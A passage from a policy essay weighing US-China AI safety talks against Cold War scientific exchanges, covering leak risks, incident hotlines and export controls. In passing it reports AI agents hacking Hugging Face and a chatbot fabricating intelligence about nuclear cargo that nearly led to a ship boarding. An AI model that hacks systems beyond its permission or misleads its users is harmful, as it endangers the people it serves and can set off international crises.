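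Bucknall and colleagues reasoned about what could leak but did not collect cases of actual leaks. They left the benefits of cooperation for later research, so officials can use their ranking to choose topics but not to judge whether the talks are worthwhile.

Ending the talks would still leave China other ways to acquire American AI technology. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Beijing called the charge groundless (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). If the agencies are right, the firms needed access to the models, not to safety talks. The Soviet Union likewise got most of the valuable Western technology it collected through spies and illegal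 trade.

### Who would learn more from contact

In fusion research, the United States lost more than the Soviet Union when visits stopped, because it published more. In AI, the positions are partly reversed. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish the weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds) of many of their models. An American laboratory can download a model and test it for months without meeting anyone from China. The leading American companies keep the weights of their strongest models private, and they have not released some of those models at all.

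A Chinese delegation would therefore have more to learn about the models themselves from a frank technical meeting than an American delegation would. This makes the concern about leaking knowledge stronger than it was in fusion, and the concern about losing sight of the other side's work weaker.

But Americans can't learn from the weights how a company tested a model before release, what went wrong inside the company, what it is still training, or what the Chinese government would do in an emergency. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials similarly argue that talks offer insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Their argument is most convincing about the risks and vulnerabilities, since Americans can study many of the advances by running the models. American companies already publish a good deal about their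 safety tests, so Washington might have more to gain than Beijing from talking about testing.

The answer could change quickly if Chinese developers stopped publishing weights. American researchers would then be much closer to the position of the fusion office in 1983, which depended on what its counterparts chose to tell it. For now, neither side can learn much technical detail from the talks, because a Treasury secretary and a vice-premier have led them as part of their trade negotiations.

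### What an incident channel would do

The most useful message in a crisis might be an explanation of what happened. In July 2026 a swarm of 700 AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. If similar agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing could easily mistake the accident for an American attack. American officials could call to explain the accident and help Chinese engineers stop it. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that named contacts, a system for classifying incidents, and emergency procedures would help clarify "facts and intentions" early in a crisis. He thought the two sides could do this without trusting each other first.

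AI may also cause a crisis by misleading the people who use it. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a republished blog post, describes a CNN report that an American military analyst's chatbot identified the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst noticed that the intelligence was baseless. The post is secondhand and inconsistent about the year, so its details may be unreliable. If the account is roughly right, the senior analyst's care prevented the crisis, and a hotline would have become useful only after the boarding.

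The two governments have not said what would trigger an alert, as *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted in September. In mid-November EconoTimes (2026) reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* that the governments had not said who would staff the channel either. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, proposes settling which incidents to report, how soon, and what happens to a side that fails to report one. Those terms would matter because a government that had just lost control of a model might not report it, out of embarrassment or fear of revealing what the model could do.

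Beijing's past conduct in crises is discouraging. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, with several military channels still suspended over Pelosi's visit, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. A hotline is of little use if officials don't have permission to answer it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, argue for regular talks before a crisis. That seems sensible, though such talks would not have helped in 2023 if Chinese leaders refused the call to send a message.

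In the Soviet case, scientists were more effective in slow work, such as monitoring nuclear tests, than in the crises of 1983. If AI safety dialogue follows the same pattern, it may be most useful between emergencies, when officials can agree on what an alert means.

### How AI differs from the old exchanges

In the 1980s the American government paid for most exchanges and issued every visa, so it could cut them fairly easily. Today companies hold most of the important knowledge about advanced AI, and Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, sees little sign of companies in the official talks. Suspending those talks would therefore interrupt much less technical contact than the 1980 cutback did. Their absence also weakens the alert system, because Washington could not have warned Beijing about OpenAI's agents until OpenAI told Washington, or someone else found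 out.

The technical gap between the two sides is also smaller. Huxiu's post cites a Stanford comparison in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points in a ranking based on users' preferences. A lead of that size means users would prefer the American model in only about 55 percent of direct comparisons. This measure is narrow and leaves out unreleased models. The gap in chips is larger, and Bessent thinks China's own chip industry is "probably many years behind". With a small gap in models, China has less to learn overall, but one good technique might be enough to put it ahead.

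Washington protects its lead in chips with export controls, which it has kept separate from the safety talks. It tightened them three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the meeting went ahead. Chinese officials had also come to New York twelve days after the distillation charges. Beijing has so far been willing to discuss AI safety while Washington restricts technology exports, although the suspensions over Taiwan suggest that this willingness has limits.

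AI also changes faster than fusion did. After a two-year halt, American fusion scientists could catch up on most of what they had missed. More than two years passed between the AI talks in Geneva and New York, and by then officials were discussing very different systems. Traffic on OpenRouter, a service through which developers use many companies' models, gives one indication of the pace. According to Huxiu's post, American models had 76 percent of that traffic in September 2025, and a year later Chinese models were handling about three times as much as American ones. A suspension of even six months could leave officials with badly outdated information. For the same reason, a leaked technique would lose its value sooner than a radar design did.

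The biggest difference from the Soviet exchanges is that these talks are about safety. Canceling a coal-mining delegation did not make Americans less safe. If a Chinese company lost control of a model that spread through foreign networks, Americans could be among the victims, so Washington would put them at risk by withholding a useful warning or safety method. The closest Soviet parallel is reactor safety, where the 1980 cutback stopped talks that might have benefited both countries.

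A threat to walk out of AI safety talks is less believable than a threat to cut scientific exchanges was. Moscow could imagine Washington giving up fusion visits, but a government that says it fears an AI disaster will have trouble convincing its rival that it would rather not talk. The threat might still work if the rival wanted the talks more. Chinese commentators in Asia Times (2026) argue instead that Washington asked for the talks because it feared it was losing the race. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but if Beijing believes them, it will not concede much to keep the talks going.

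The American and Chinese governments also disagree on some of what counts as safety. Beijing objects to measures that would keep it from catching up. Trump told the Shenzhen meeting that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A proposal to slow AI development can be both a precaution and a way to hold back a rival, which was seldom true of US-Soviet proposals to study ocean currents.

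### The case for withholding talks

The prominent skeptics mostly want to deny China technology or avoid binding rules, and do not call for an end to safety talks. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that a Chinese lead in AI would be a "grave danger", but his essay called for slower development and argued more for protecting a lead than for refusing to meet. Harjani doubts that an alert system will do much to reduce competition, but supports it as a modest way to build confidence. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) predicts that future engagement with Beijing will manage tensions and test commitments without resolving the main conflicts. Heritage took a similar position in 1986, when Phillips wanted stricter exchanges but not an end to them.

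A fuller case for withholding would start with the leak risks that Bucknall and colleagues describe. Its supporters could add that governments and companies often use standards bodies to favor their own products. Bucknall and colleagues give Chinese examples, though they consider such misuse the exception. Lenczowski's old objection, that Moscow chose its participants and gave them tasks, would also apply. Chinese AI researchers have more freedom than Soviet physicists did, but a researcher at a Chinese company could not easily refuse a state request.

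These are good reasons to restrict topics and prepare delegates carefully. They would justify ending the talks only if officials could not keep to the safer topics, or if Beijing used the meetings to delay precautions that Washington would otherwise take.

### How advocates of dialogue use the Cold War

Bucknall and colleagues rely on the Soviet precedent more than the others do. They cite the Joint Verification Experiment, in which Americans and Soviets measured each other's nuclear tests, as cooperation "despite intense rivalry". The experiment helped the two governments agree on how to verify limits on testing, but it took place in 1988, less than a year after Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles. It shows what rivals can do when relations are improving, but provides little evidence about how to keep talks going when relations are worsening, as they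 were in 1980.

Their other nuclear example fits more closely. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets, and Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had them too. An AI developer could share a safety method for the same reason, if it could separate the method from whatever made its models powerful. They also cite the ITER fusion project, which rivals joined to share the cost. That precedent applies less to safety talks, because most of them cost little.

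Journalists have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The comparison is partly fair, since the hotline let leaders communicate directly in a crisis. But Washington kept the hotline open throughout the 1980s while cutting the scientific exchanges, so it is a precedent for protecting an emergency channel from sanctions. The hotline does not show that the incident channel needs a wider program of scientific contact around it.

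Some of the better arguments for talking do not depend on the Cold War comparison. Sun argues for dialogue because both countries are vulnerable to the same accidents. George Chen of the Asia Group, an American consulting firm, told Lim and Kok that he expects cooperation only on certain common interests, with harder subjects such as distillation left until the two sides trust each other more. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggested to Yuyuan Tantian that his state could begin cooperating with China while Washington moved more slowly. American scientists used a similar private route in the 1980s, when an environmental group put seismometers in Kazakhstan. That was possible because Gorbachev wanted it, and a Californian initiative would likewise need Beijing's consent.
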